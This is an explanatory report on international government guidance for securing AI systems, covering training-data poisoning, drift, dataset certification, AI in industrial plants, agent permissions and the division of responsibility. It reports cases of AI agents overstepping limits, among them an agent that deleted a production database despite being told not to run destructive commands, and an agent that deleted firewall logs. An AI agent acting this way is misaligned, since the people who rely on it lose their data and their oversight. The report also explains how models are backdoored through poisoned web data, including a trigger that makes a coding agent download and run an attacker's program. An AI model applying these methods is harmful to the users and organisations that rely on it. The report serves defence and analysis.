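Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60. To test whether so few images could do harm, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of cases. They also bought some expired domains and, over six months, recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have corrupted but did not. They checked two datasets for earlier attacks and found no evidence of any.

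The NSA and its partners ask curators to publish a hash of every item in a dataset, and users to discard any item that doesn't match its hash. They also ask curators to download the data again periodically and review any changes.

The age of a dataset strongly affects how well this works. Conceptual Captions 3M, from 2018, lists 3.3 million images. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Suppose a company downloads the dataset and an attacker supplied 2,640 of the changed images, roughly the number that $1,000 worth of expired domains would have provided. Suppose also that 300 of the unchanged images were already poisoned when the curators collected them.

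| What has happened to the image | Number | Result of the hash check |
|---|---|---|
| The link no longer works | 400,000 | Nothing to check |
| Changed harmlessly, for example resized | 1,797,360 | Discarded |
| Replaced by the attacker after collection | 2,640 | Discarded |
| Unchanged and clean | 1,099,700 | Accepted |
| Unchanged but poisoned before collection | 300 | Accepted |

The check stops the $1,000 attack completely. But it also discards about 680 harmless images for every malicious one and leaves the company with a third of the dataset, a loss the agencies don't mention. The 300 older poisoned images all pass because the curators recorded the hashes of the poisoned versions. Their share of the data triples, from 300 in 3.3 million to 300 in 1.1 million.

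Curators need to record the hash when they first collect and check an image, not when they publish the list. The COYO-700M dataset took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day of its release, an attacker could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Hashes computed that day would have matched any images the attacker had substituted.

A perceptual hash, which stays the same when somebody resizes a picture, would keep many of the harmless images. But Carlini and colleagues reject it as a defence because attackers can design a poisoned picture to match the original picture's hash. The maintainers of six datasets added ordinary hashes of the image contents after the researchers warned them. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had none.

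### Snapshots and crawls

Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but twice a month the site makes a copy that AI developers download. An attacker can edit an article just before it is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. The copy keeps the false text even if an editor corrects the live article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues could predict, to within about 30 minutes, when most articles would be copied, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia.

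NSA and its partners repeat the 6.5% figure but leave out the researchers' caveat that limits on editing and bans on suspicious users would probably keep a real attacker well below it. The agencies recommend copying the articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough to review them before releasing the copy. According to Carlini and colleagues, allowing a day for review instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. A longer review wouldn't stop subtle edits that look correct to people.

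General crawls of the web are harder to protect because they have no curator and no original version to compare with. The agencies suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. They advise organisations that can't check such data properly to avoid it until better infrastructure for establishing trust exists. Few small developers could follow this advice and still train a language model from scratch. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two well-known open text collections, DCLM and FineWeb, consist entirely of material from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

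Graf and colleagues also studied an attack that posts text in the comment sections of many websites at once, which could get around the agencies' test of whether websites agree. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed developers' quality filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that text aimed at a random page reaches the training data. An attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, which is feasible with automated posting.

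### How much poison an attacker needs

The agencies recommend countering deliberately corrupted data by removing statistical outliers before training and by securing the systems that process the data. They also suggest combining several models, so that a majority vote can override a poisoned model's output. If there are few poisoned examples, they suggest adding clean data so that the model loses what it learned from them.

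The same part of the document covers data problems that arise without an attacker. Metadata may be missing, for example, and a column of temperatures is hard to use if nobody recorded the units. Duplicates can make a model learn the repeated examples too closely, and unrepresentative samples can bias it. For these problems, the agencies recommend ordinary quality control, such as removing near-duplicates and keeping training and test data separate.

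The advice to add clean data works poorly against backdoors. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, then the largest experiment on poisoning language models from the start of training. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

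With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 documents were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of their training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a finished chat model further. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Meeting the agencies' condition that the poisoned examples be few therefore gives little assurance, because a few can be enough to compromise a model.

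Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach a model. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but they found that a similar backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training on clean data alone.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a more dangerous backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They poisoned a model's initial training data, then used only clean data to turn the model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The poisoned documents stated in ordinary prose that certain file paths call for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. For 92.7% of requests that mentioned such a path, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts.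 It almost never did so for requests without such a path, and it scored as well as a clean model on ordinary tests.

This attack used about 500,000 short documents, or 0.1% of the training text, which is far more than 250. At the success rate that Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to try about 385 million pages to plant that many through comments. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, Hu and colleagues could still make the agent issue the command, but only for 1.4% of requests in a single training run.

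The effects of other kinds of poisoning can weaken with further training. Graf and colleagues made models prefer one brand to another by poisoning 0.1% of the training text. Their largest model chose the attacker's brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but the difference fell to 2.6 points after clean chat training. The two studies taught their models different behaviours in different ways, so success with one attack is weak evidence about the other.

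The share of poisoned data can also matter more than the number of poisoned examples. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned data reduces a model's general ability to predict text. The damage grew roughly as Cε^a, where ε is the share of poisoned data, and C and a depend on the model and its training. Adding clean data should therefore reduce the damage from this kind of attack. It may also limit campaigns such as Poison Fountain, which Landymore (2026) describes in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* as an attempt to feed AI companies' web crawlers a practically endless supply of faulty code.

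Filtering can fail even when the defender knows about the attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that mentioned or visibly favoured the target and trained other models on the rest, but those models still came to favour it. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data reliably removed the effect, including one in which another model rewrote every answer. Filtering with exact knowledge of how the attack worked also failed.

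Draganov and colleagues mostly used datasets in which every example was poisoned. They found that the effect depended on the poisoned share, so adding clean data would help. Combining several models might not help, because the attack worked on models from different companies. Testing the trained models sometimes revealed the attack, and the researchers recommend such tests as well as checking the data. The agencies ask for testing after training, but most of their measures against poisoning apply before or during training.

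### Telling data drift from poisoning

Data drift occurs when the data a system receives comes to differ from the data its model was trained on. NSA and its partners regard it as natural and expected. Their examples include a supplier that switches from miles to kilometres, an antivirus program that encounters a new type of malware, and a company merger that changes which files employees normally open. The agencies recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, comparing current data statistically with the training data, and retraining regularly. In high-stakes uses such as healthcare, they want operators to monitor performance continuously and examine the input data directly.

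The agencies suggest using the speed of a change to tell drift from an attack. Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first clue, but their own example of miles and kilometres would cause an abrupt change without an attacker. An attacker can also poison the data gradually.

Poisoned training data can affect a model only when somebody trains it, which makes a better test possible. Suppose the hospital group keeps 1,000 old patient records as a fixed test and checks 1,000 new ones each month. In January, the model summarises 96% of both sets correctly. By June it still gets 96% on the fixed set but only 88% on new records, because the hospitals have introduced a new form. Nobody has retrained the model since January, so poisoned training data can't explain the fall. Drift is the likely cause, although an attacker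 might be tampering with the new records.

The group then retrains the model on recent records. Its score on new records rises to 95%, but its score on the fixed set falls to 91%, and most of the extra errors are omitted penicillin allergies. Poisoning is now a serious possibility, though a mistake in the new training data could have the same effect. The group should go back to the old model and use its provenance records to find out who supplied the records that involve penicillin. It could also retrain the model several times, leaving out a different supplier's records each time, to see when the errors disappear.

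Regular retraining is the agencies' main remedy for drift, but each round gives attackers another chance to poison the model. The group therefore has to repeat both tests after each update and protect the fixed set from anyone who can edit the training data. Neither test would reveal a backdoor unless the records contained its trigger.

### Whether anyone can certify a clean dataset

NSA and its partner agencies ask for several kinds of assurance, some much stronger than others. Developers of foundation models, the large general models that others build on, should certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, and buyers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate to that effect. The agencies ask more of curators, who should certify, to the best of their ability, that a dataset contains no malicious or inaccurate material at all when they publish it.

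A certificate that data contains no known malicious material is achievable. A developer can compare its data with lists of malicious files and websites, remove any matches and sign a statement. But a developer that has never looked for poisoned data can also truthfully say that it knows of none, so the certificate is informative only if it describes the search.

Nobody can currently give the stronger assurance for data from the open web. If 250 of a billion documents were poisoned, inspectors reading at random would need to read about 12 million to have a 95% chance of seeing even one poisoned document. At a minute each, that would take 200,000 hours, and the inspectors might not recognise the poison.

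Automatic filters are faster, but attackers can compensate by planting more documents. A filter that caught 90% of the poison would leave 25 of the 250 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to poison the model in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. An attacker who expected this would plant 2,500 documents, and 250 would get through. If the filter also wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand, people would have a million false alarms to review. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch almost all the poison, and that nobody can guarantee clean data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, also warns that any large dataset may contain adversarial material.

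Even a reliable certificate for a dataset wouldn't prove that a developer used only that dataset. Cryptographers can produce a proof for every step of training, but according to *Training Witnesses* (2026), such methods are usually too slow. One takes up to a second per step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 10 billion weights would need up to 1,000 seconds per step, or about three years for 100,000 steps. Statistical methods need less computation but are poor at detecting undeclared training data.

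Another approach is to prove that a limited amount of poisoned data could not change a model's behaviour, wherever it was in the training set. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) does this by expressing the whole training process as one optimisation problem. The guarantee is exact, but it applies only to a particular starting point and order of the data. The optimisation problem grows with every training step, so the method is probably impractical for large language models.

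Certificates of origin are more realistic. *TAIBOM* (2025) proposes signed declarations of the datasets behind a model, which software could check automatically. It finds that two existing formats for software bills of materials can record a file's hash, but one has no structured way to track versions of a dataset and the other has no systematic way to link a dataset to a particular model. Such links would let a customer quickly find which models had used a dataset that later turned out to be poisoned. Origin matters for models as well as data, because Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that both poisoned datasets and poisoned versions of a model can make coding agents run an attacker's program.

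The agencies accept that filtering web data is a "best-effort endeavor" and that they can't yet prescribe exact methods. Ideally, they would like developers to describe their filters and provide test results. A useful certificate could therefore list the data's sources and collection dates, the filters used, and the share of planted test poison the filters caught. A buyer could use it to compare two suppliers, but would still have to assume that some poison had got through. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run and requiring a person's approval for risky ones. This could stop the malicious download even if nobody found the documents that caused it.

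## What the guidance asks for industrial control systems and AI agents

An organisation that can't rule out poisoned data or a hidden backdoor can still limit what its AI system is able to do. The 2023 guidelines asked providers to restrict the actions an AI component can trigger. The agencies have since developed this idea for industrial plants and AI agents, where a model's output can become an action before anyone reads it.

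Such limits are worthwhile even for a very accurate model. A model that makes 10,000 decisions a week and gets one in 10,000 wrong still makes about one mistake a week. The harm from that mistake depends on whether the model can only send reminders or can also open the gates of a dam.

### Why mistakes matter more in industrial plants

In December 2025 CISA, ASD and agencies from five other countries published four principles for bringing AI into operational technology (OT), the computers that run equipment in places such as power stations, pipelines and waterworks. The oil company BP and several technology companies contributed.

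Errors in physical systems can be harder to reverse than a wrong insurance payment. A waterworks, for example, can't recall water that people have already drunk. Problems in a plant can also escalate before operators notice them. Control equipment often has strict time limits, so a correct answer that arrives late may be useless. Shutting down isn't always safe either, because a shutdown triggered by a false alarm at a power station could leave customers without electricity.

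The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, partly because these models can produce plausible but false information. They don't object to language models elsewhere in the business, where they are typically used in the company's offices, possibly on data exported from the plant. Predictive models, which might detect early signs of wear in a turbine, typically run close to the equipment.

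### The four principles for operational technology

The first principle is to understand AI, including its effect on the people who work with it. Operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand and may overlook a danger that the AI has missed. The agencies therefore want staff to practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

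False alarms also burden operators. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 pumps, two of which will fail this month. It flags both, but also 2% of the 998 healthy pumps, or about 20. Only one alarm in 11 is real, and operators may start to ignore the alarms. The agencies want operators to know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real faults.

The second principle is to consider whether AI suits the plant or whether established technology would do. The agencies give the example of a fictional company that wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and requires false alarms to be rare. The only risk they mention in the example is that the company replaces equipment too early. A missed failure could be worse, especially if the company has cut routine inspections because it trusts the model.

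This principle also covers suppliers, since some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies advise operators to demand details of these features in the contract, ask whether the device can work without a constant connection, and keep the ability to turn the AI off. Operators should also protect network diagrams and other engineering data, which stay useful to attackers for years.

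Under the third principle, on governance and assurance, managers, engineers and security staff share defined responsibilities for the AI. They first test it away from the live plant, then on more realistic equipment. The agencies warn that most international technical standards for AI are meant for office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure. A general AI certificate therefore doesn't prove that a system is safe in a plant.

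The fourth principle is to build in oversight and failsafes. The agencies say humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety. If the AI only gives advice, engineers can put its recommendations through the same approval process as any other change. For AI that adjusts equipment directly, the agencies recommend safety limits, independent sensors and points at which a person can intervene.

Suppose a waterworks normally adds 1.0 milligram of chlorine per litre and lets an AI system vary the dose between 0.8 and 1.2. An ordinary controller blocks any dose outside that range unless an operator approves it. If an independent sensor detects too much chlorine, the controller overrides the AI and returns the dose to 1.0 milligram. The agencies want operators to plan for returning to conventional automation or manual control, and to include this in their emergency procedures. A waterworks that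 scrapped its old controller, or stopped training staff to dose by hand, would have no fallback.

The agencies also prefer that plants push data out to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent connection into the plant. An attacker who took over the AI would then have no direct route to the pumps, but the AI couldn't adjust the pumps either. The waterworks would have to give up some of this protection to let the AI control the dose, so the preferred design in effect favours AI that only advises.

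### Five kinds of risk from AI agents

AI agents are designed to act on their output. In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries issued guidance that Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes as the partnership's first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents. The agencies divide the risks into five kinds.

Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its task requires. For example, a calendar assistant may be able to read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

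Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up the system. In the agencies' scenario, a company adds another firm's scheduling component to its customer support agent without properly reviewing what the component can access. The system checks permissions only when it starts, so the agent keeps acting on old approvals after an attacker takes over the component. Because the agents are poorly separated, the attacker can also reach the ones that handle billing and refunds.

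Behavioural risks concern what the agent does with its access. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates and can change almost any file on the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs.

Structural risks come from connections between agents, tools and data. For instance, a small flaw can make several agents pass the same unclear task back and forth until the system runs short of computing power. One agent then outputs a made-up result, which the others use as if it were true.

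Accountability risks make it hard to find out what went wrong. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, each may have made only part of the decision and logged only that part. Investigators may then be unable to tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

The categories overlap. The update agent's behaviour would have done no harm if it had lacked permission to change the logs, so the case also involves excessive privilege. Starting with access is practical because an organisation can remove permissions immediately, even though it can't reliably predict everything an agent will do.

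### The agencies' main advice on agents

ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions first, such as dropping a repetitive process that has little value.

Each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and the organisation should refuse access to any agent missing from its register. If five agents share one key, the logs can't show which of them acted, and anyone who steals the key can pose as all five. The agencies also want credentials to expire when a job ends and permissions to be checked again at every request.

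Organisations should increase an agent's access and independence in stages, and reduce them after failures. People, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person.

The advice on low-risk tasks is not entirely consistent. The agencies say at the start that organisations should use agents "only" for such tasks, but in the conclusion they recommend "beginning with" them. They also recommend combining human approval with agreement between several agents for high-stakes actions. An organisation that kept to low-risk tasks would not need this. The most likely explanation is that the agencies expect some organisations to use agents for riskier tasks, now or later.

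The Australian Signals Directorate's web summary (2026) supports the stricter version because it refers to limiting agents to low-risk tasks. The web edition of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, also supports it because it keeps the word "only". The agencies intend the limit to last until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, but they don't say how to tell when that has happened.

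### An agent that handles purchase orders

In the agencies' purchasing scenario for privilege risks, a company gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's access, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name. Security specialists call the agent a "confused deputy" because someone with little authority has misused its greater authority.

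The hospital group from the earlier example could avoid most of this. Suppose it places 120 orders a day for gloves, bandages and cleaning materials. It should first ask whether it needs an agent, since ordinary software can reorder gloves when the stock falls below 1,000 boxes. An agent is more useful for comparing suppliers' offers, which arrive in many formats.

If the group decides to use an AI agent, it could introduce the agent in three stages. The amounts in the table are illustrative because the agencies give none.

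| Stage | What the agent may do alone | What a buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read stock levels and prices, and draft orders | Checks and sends every order |
| 2 | Send orders of up to £200 to approved suppliers, to a total of £3,000 a day | Approves all other orders and checks a sample of the small ones |
| 3 | Send orders of up to £500 to approved suppliers, to a total of £10,000 a day | Approves all other orders and checks a sample of the rest |

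The agent may not add a supplier, change bank details, edit a contract or approve a payment at any stage. Like the insurer's payment system, the ordering system enforces the limits itself. The daily limit is as important as the limit on each order. Without one, a compromised agent could send 1,000 orders of £200 in a day and commit the group to £200,000. With the stage 2 daily limit, it could commit only £6,000 in the two days it might take somebody to notice.

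*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that "least privilege", the rule that everyone gets only the access their task requires, is not enough for agents, because permissions that look harmless individually can be dangerous together. If the hospital had a second agent that paid any invoice matching an order, the purchasing agent could cause payments it had no permission to make. The group should therefore require a member of staff to confirm that the goods have arrived before any person or agent pays.

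The group also has to decide whose authority counts. If a ward clerk who may spend £50 asks an agent that may spend £200, the ordering system should apply the lower limit. Otherwise the clerk could spend an extra £150 by asking the agent. The system can apply this rule only if each order records both the agent's identity and the clerk's.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends detailed limits on which tools an agent can see, whether it may use a tool at a given step, what it may enter into the tool, how much data the tool returns, and what the agent may pass on to other agents. For example, the purchasing agent would see the ordering tool and suppliers' prices, but not payment tools or suppliers' bank details. The paper adds that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such controls and should count wrongly refused requests and the burden on users as well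 as the attacks prevented.

Human approval also takes time. At two minutes an order, buyers would spend four hours a day on stage 1. If 100 of the 120 orders are small, stage 2 cuts this to 40 minutes plus the time to review the sample. Buyers may also check each request more carefully when there are fewer of them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but the figure is also consistent with many users approving them out of habit.

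The group could move to stage 2 once buyers have had to correct fewer than one draft in 100 for three months. It might do so for gloves but keep medicines at stage 1 indefinitely, because the risk depends on what the agent is ordering. An unnecessary box of gloves is a small waste, while a missing insulin order can harm a patient.

### How widely organisations use agents

Many organisations have moved beyond trials of AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026)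 put agent deployment above 50% in June. In November, EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* reported that 79% of respondents had agents in production but only 20% used them broadly and consistently.

The figures differ because "scaling", "deployment" and "in production" don't mean the same thing, and the surveys had different respondents. The figures also don't show how many organisations ignore the agencies' advice. A company may follow that advice while running thousands of agents that summarise public documents, or fail to follow it with a single agent that can move money.

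AI agents are still rare in factories, which fits the caution of the OT principles but may have other causes. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing.

A survey by the news site VentureBeat bears more directly on how much authority agents are given. It asked organisations with autonomous agents whether they let the agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests but no human review, or planned to within a year. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that 56% said yes in August, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%. The July and August surveys used separate groups of volunteers, with 140 people in August, so part of the change may reflect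 who answered. The survey did not establish why respondents had become more cautious.

KPMG (2026) found that 63% of business leaders required a person to validate agents' output in the first quarter, up from 22% a year earlier. This increase came before the May guidance, so the guidance can't have caused it. Organisations may have learned caution from their own experience.

### Prudent, overtaken or too general

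Supporters of the cautious approach can point to real accidents. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports that an agent deleted the production database of the start-up PocketOS in nine seconds. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) describes what is probably the same incident and adds that the agent had been explicitly told not to run destructive commands. This supports the agencies' emphasis on access, because an agent without permission to delete the database could not have deleted it, however it interpreted its instructions.

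*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls least privilege one of the clearest areas of emerging consensus on managing the risks of agents, and cites similar advice from Singapore and China. China's industry ministry goes further than the Five Eyes agencies by telling organisations not to let agents use administrator privileges at all.

Governments agree less on how fast to proceed. A week after the Five Eyes guidance, China published a policy on agents that sets safety principles but also promotes rapid adoption, according to Crowell & Moring. The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency gains, which is harder for a company whose competitors do the opposite. The agencies' own leaders also stressed speed in a joint statement that June, which Berger (2026) reported in *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat,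 Urges Companies to Adopt AI*. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) quotes the leaders as saying that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years".

The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is the part of the guidance most likely to become outdated. Companies already use agents to change live software, and a blanket limit gives them little help in deciding which changes are safe. The advice on identity, narrow access and gradual expansion should stay useful longer because it doesn't depend on how capable agents are. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes, but companies will probably also give them more valuable work, so a single mistake or break-in could do more damage.

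The research company Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* calls the agencies' caution thoughtful and pragmatic, but interprets their remarks about immature evaluation methods as an admission that general guidance has inherent limits. Forrester recommends its own framework of 39 controls to fill the gap, so it has a commercial interest in finding one. Still, the hospital group would have had to work out every amount in its purchasing plan itself. The agencies may supply more detail in separate documents, as the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses* does for the software that connects a model to its tools.

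## How responsibility is divided between providers and deployers

The hospital group's purchasing agent could fail because of its model, the software around the model or the permissions the group gave it. A different organisation may control each of these, so it matters which organisation the agencies expect to prevent a failure.

### The 2023 rule

In the 2023 guidelines, the UK NCSC and its partners define a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A company that pays a contractor to build a chatbot and releases it under its own name is therefore a provider, even if nobody on its staff can program.

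In the simplest arrangement, one provider handles everything from data collection to maintenance, and the user only types questions and reads answers. The agencies consider this increasingly uncommon because providers build other companies' models, data and services into their own systems. The insurer from the earlier example is therefore both a user of the AI company's model and the provider of its own claims assistant. If the insurer licenses the assistant to brokers, the brokers are users of the assistant.

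The agencies say providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the supply chain. Providers should build in protection where possible and make the most secure setting the default. If providers can't remove a risk, they should tell users that they and their own users are accepting it, and advise them on using the component securely.

The AI company can't eliminate prompt injection, for example, so it should warn the insurer that a PDF may contain instructions and advise restricting what the model can trigger. The insurer has the same duty to the brokers. Forwarding the AI company's general warning wouldn't be enough, because only the insurer knows that its assistant can start a payment.

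The rule's weakness is that providers decide for themselves which risks they can't remove. For example, an extra check might stop half of all prompt injections but double the model's response time. The agencies don't say whether a provider may reject such a check as too slow and issue a warning instead. A user who can't inspect the model would struggle to dispute that decision.

### The division in later documents

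The later documents keep a role for suppliers but describe the deployer's work in much more detail.

| Document | Main tasks of suppliers | Main tasks of deployers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 guidelines | Protect users down the chain, and explain the remaining risks | Few of their own, unless they are also providers |
| 2024 deployment guidance | Provide a threat model | Secure, test, monitor and update the system |
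| 2025 data guidance | Filter training data and give assurances about it | Ask for certification, review suppliers' claims and protect their own data |
| March 2026 supply chain guidance | Report and respond to flaws and incidents | Investigate suppliers and put shared responsibilities in contracts |
| May 2026 agent guidance | Build in identities, limits and human oversight | Introduce agents in stages, monitor them and assign accountability |

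In 2024, the NSA and its partners told deployers to require a threat model from the system's primary developer and to consider their security needs when drawing up contracts. If part of the supply chain can't meet the deployer's standards, the deployer should make sure it understands and accepts the risk. The agencies also advised deployers to prefer systems whose developer "takes an active interest" in security after release. This is weaker than the 2023 guidance, which said providers should take responsibility for security after release.

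The 2025 data guidance gives responsibilities to both providers and deployers. The NSA and its partners write that organisations are ultimately responsible for keeping malicious material out of the data they use, but also that those who train and fine-tune models must ultimately deal with poisoning. These statements are compatible if each organisation is responsible for the data it supplies. A hospital that only runs a model would then check the notes it feeds in, while the developer would check the training data. The hospital would still have to review the developer's claims, if possible, before accepting the model.

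NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the Australian-led guidance of March 2026, warns that unclear responsibilities between a customer and a supplier can leave security gaps. It recommends a contract that sets out each party's responsibilities. The contract might also give the customer the right to audit the supplier and bar the supplier from training models on the customer's data.

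In their advice on AI agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners address the section on design mainly to developers, the section on development to developers and vendors, and the section on deployment and operation to vendors and operators. They don't define these terms, and a company that builds an agent on someone else's model and sells it could be both a developer and a vendor. They also tell organisations to define legal accountability and "risk ownership" in their policies, without suggesting who should bear either. A hospital could name the manager who answers for an agent in its internal policy, but that policy wouldn't bind the agent's supplier.

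### Whether the burden has moved to deployers

The agencies wrote the 2024 guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by others, and they refer readers to the 2023 guidelines for design and development. The 2024 guidance therefore naturally lists more tasks for deployers, and the longer list doesn't by itself show that the agencies changed their minds about how to divide responsibility.

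However, the agencies' assumptions about deployers have changed. In 2023 they made providers responsible on the grounds that users typically lack the visibility or expertise to fully understand the risks of an AI system. In an appendix to the 2026 agent guidance, they tell organisations to use only components that the system's owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of". Few organisations could meet that condition for a large language model, because even its developers can't fully explain its behaviour.

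Under the 2023 rule, the provider should offer that information to deployers unasked, whereas the 2024 and 2025 documents tell the deployer to demand it, as a threat model or a certificate. The result is the same if the supplier cooperates, but if it doesn't, the deployer has to accept the risk or find another product.

None of the documents withdraws the 2023 rule, so they are consistent in principle. In practice, part of the burden has moved to deployers, who have many new tasks, including checking on their suppliers, but no new means of making a supplier answer.

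### The comparison with cloud computing

Cloud companies have long divided security work with their customers under a "shared responsibility model". Microsoft explains that an organisation with its own data centre has to protect everything in it, and that some of this work passes to the cloud company when the organisation moves to the cloud. The cloud company does least if the customer only rents computers, more if it provides a platform for the customer's own programs, and most if it supplies a finished application.

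Microsoft applies the same idea to AI, distinguishing the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. This is narrower than the 2023 rule, which concerns the results for users. For example, if a customer sets the permissions on a folder of medical records and accidentally makes it public, dividing responsibility by task makes the customer responsible. Under the 2023 rule, the provider should also have made the folder private by default and warned the customer before it became public.

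An industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, has developed the cloud model further. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. In its main example, a prompt injection makes a customer service chatbot reveal personal data:

- The model's developer answers for how easily the model falls for such attacks, and for documenting its known weaknesses.
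- The cloud company answers for isolating its customers from one another.
- The application's developer answers for checking input and restricting what data the chatbot can reach.
- The organisation that runs the chatbot answers for classifying its data and planning for incidents.

This is more precise than anything in the joint guidance, and it gives each party something to repair after an attack. But CoSAI can't always follow its own principle. For example, CoSAI lists responsibility for the documents a model retrieves as "shared" when the application runs on a managed AI platform.

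Responsibility for AI security is hard to divide because a single attack can involve both the provider's model and the deployer's application. For example, a language model can follow text in a retrieved document as if it were an instruction, which can let an attacker do damage through the application's permissions. In ordinary cloud computing, the boundary between provider and customer is fairly clear because a mistake in a customer's program rarely changes how the provider's own systems behave.

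CoSAI assigns more accountability to suppliers as agents become more autonomous. The user or their organisation is accountable when a person starts every action, and the application's developer is accountable when the agent works within limits under supervision. At the highest levels of autonomy, the developer shares accountability with the company that supplies the agent platform, while the organisation still sets the agent's boundaries. The Five Eyes agencies have published no comparable scale.

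Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished applications, such as its own Copilot products, because these require the least expertise from the customer. This is sensible advice for a small firm, although Microsoft also profits from it. Microsoft still expects customers of every type of service to set usage policies, train staff, and manage accounts and devices. CoSAI adds that customers of finished applications can see little of how the model behaves and may become dependent on one supplier.

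### What model suppliers promise in their contracts

Large model suppliers' standard terms leave more responsibility to the customer than the agencies' guidelines do. OpenAI's *Services Agreement* makes the customer responsible for all input and "solely responsible" for how it uses the output. OpenAI promises to follow a defined set of security measures itself, but makes no promise about the customer's security. It also agrees not to use the customer's content to improve its services without explicit consent.

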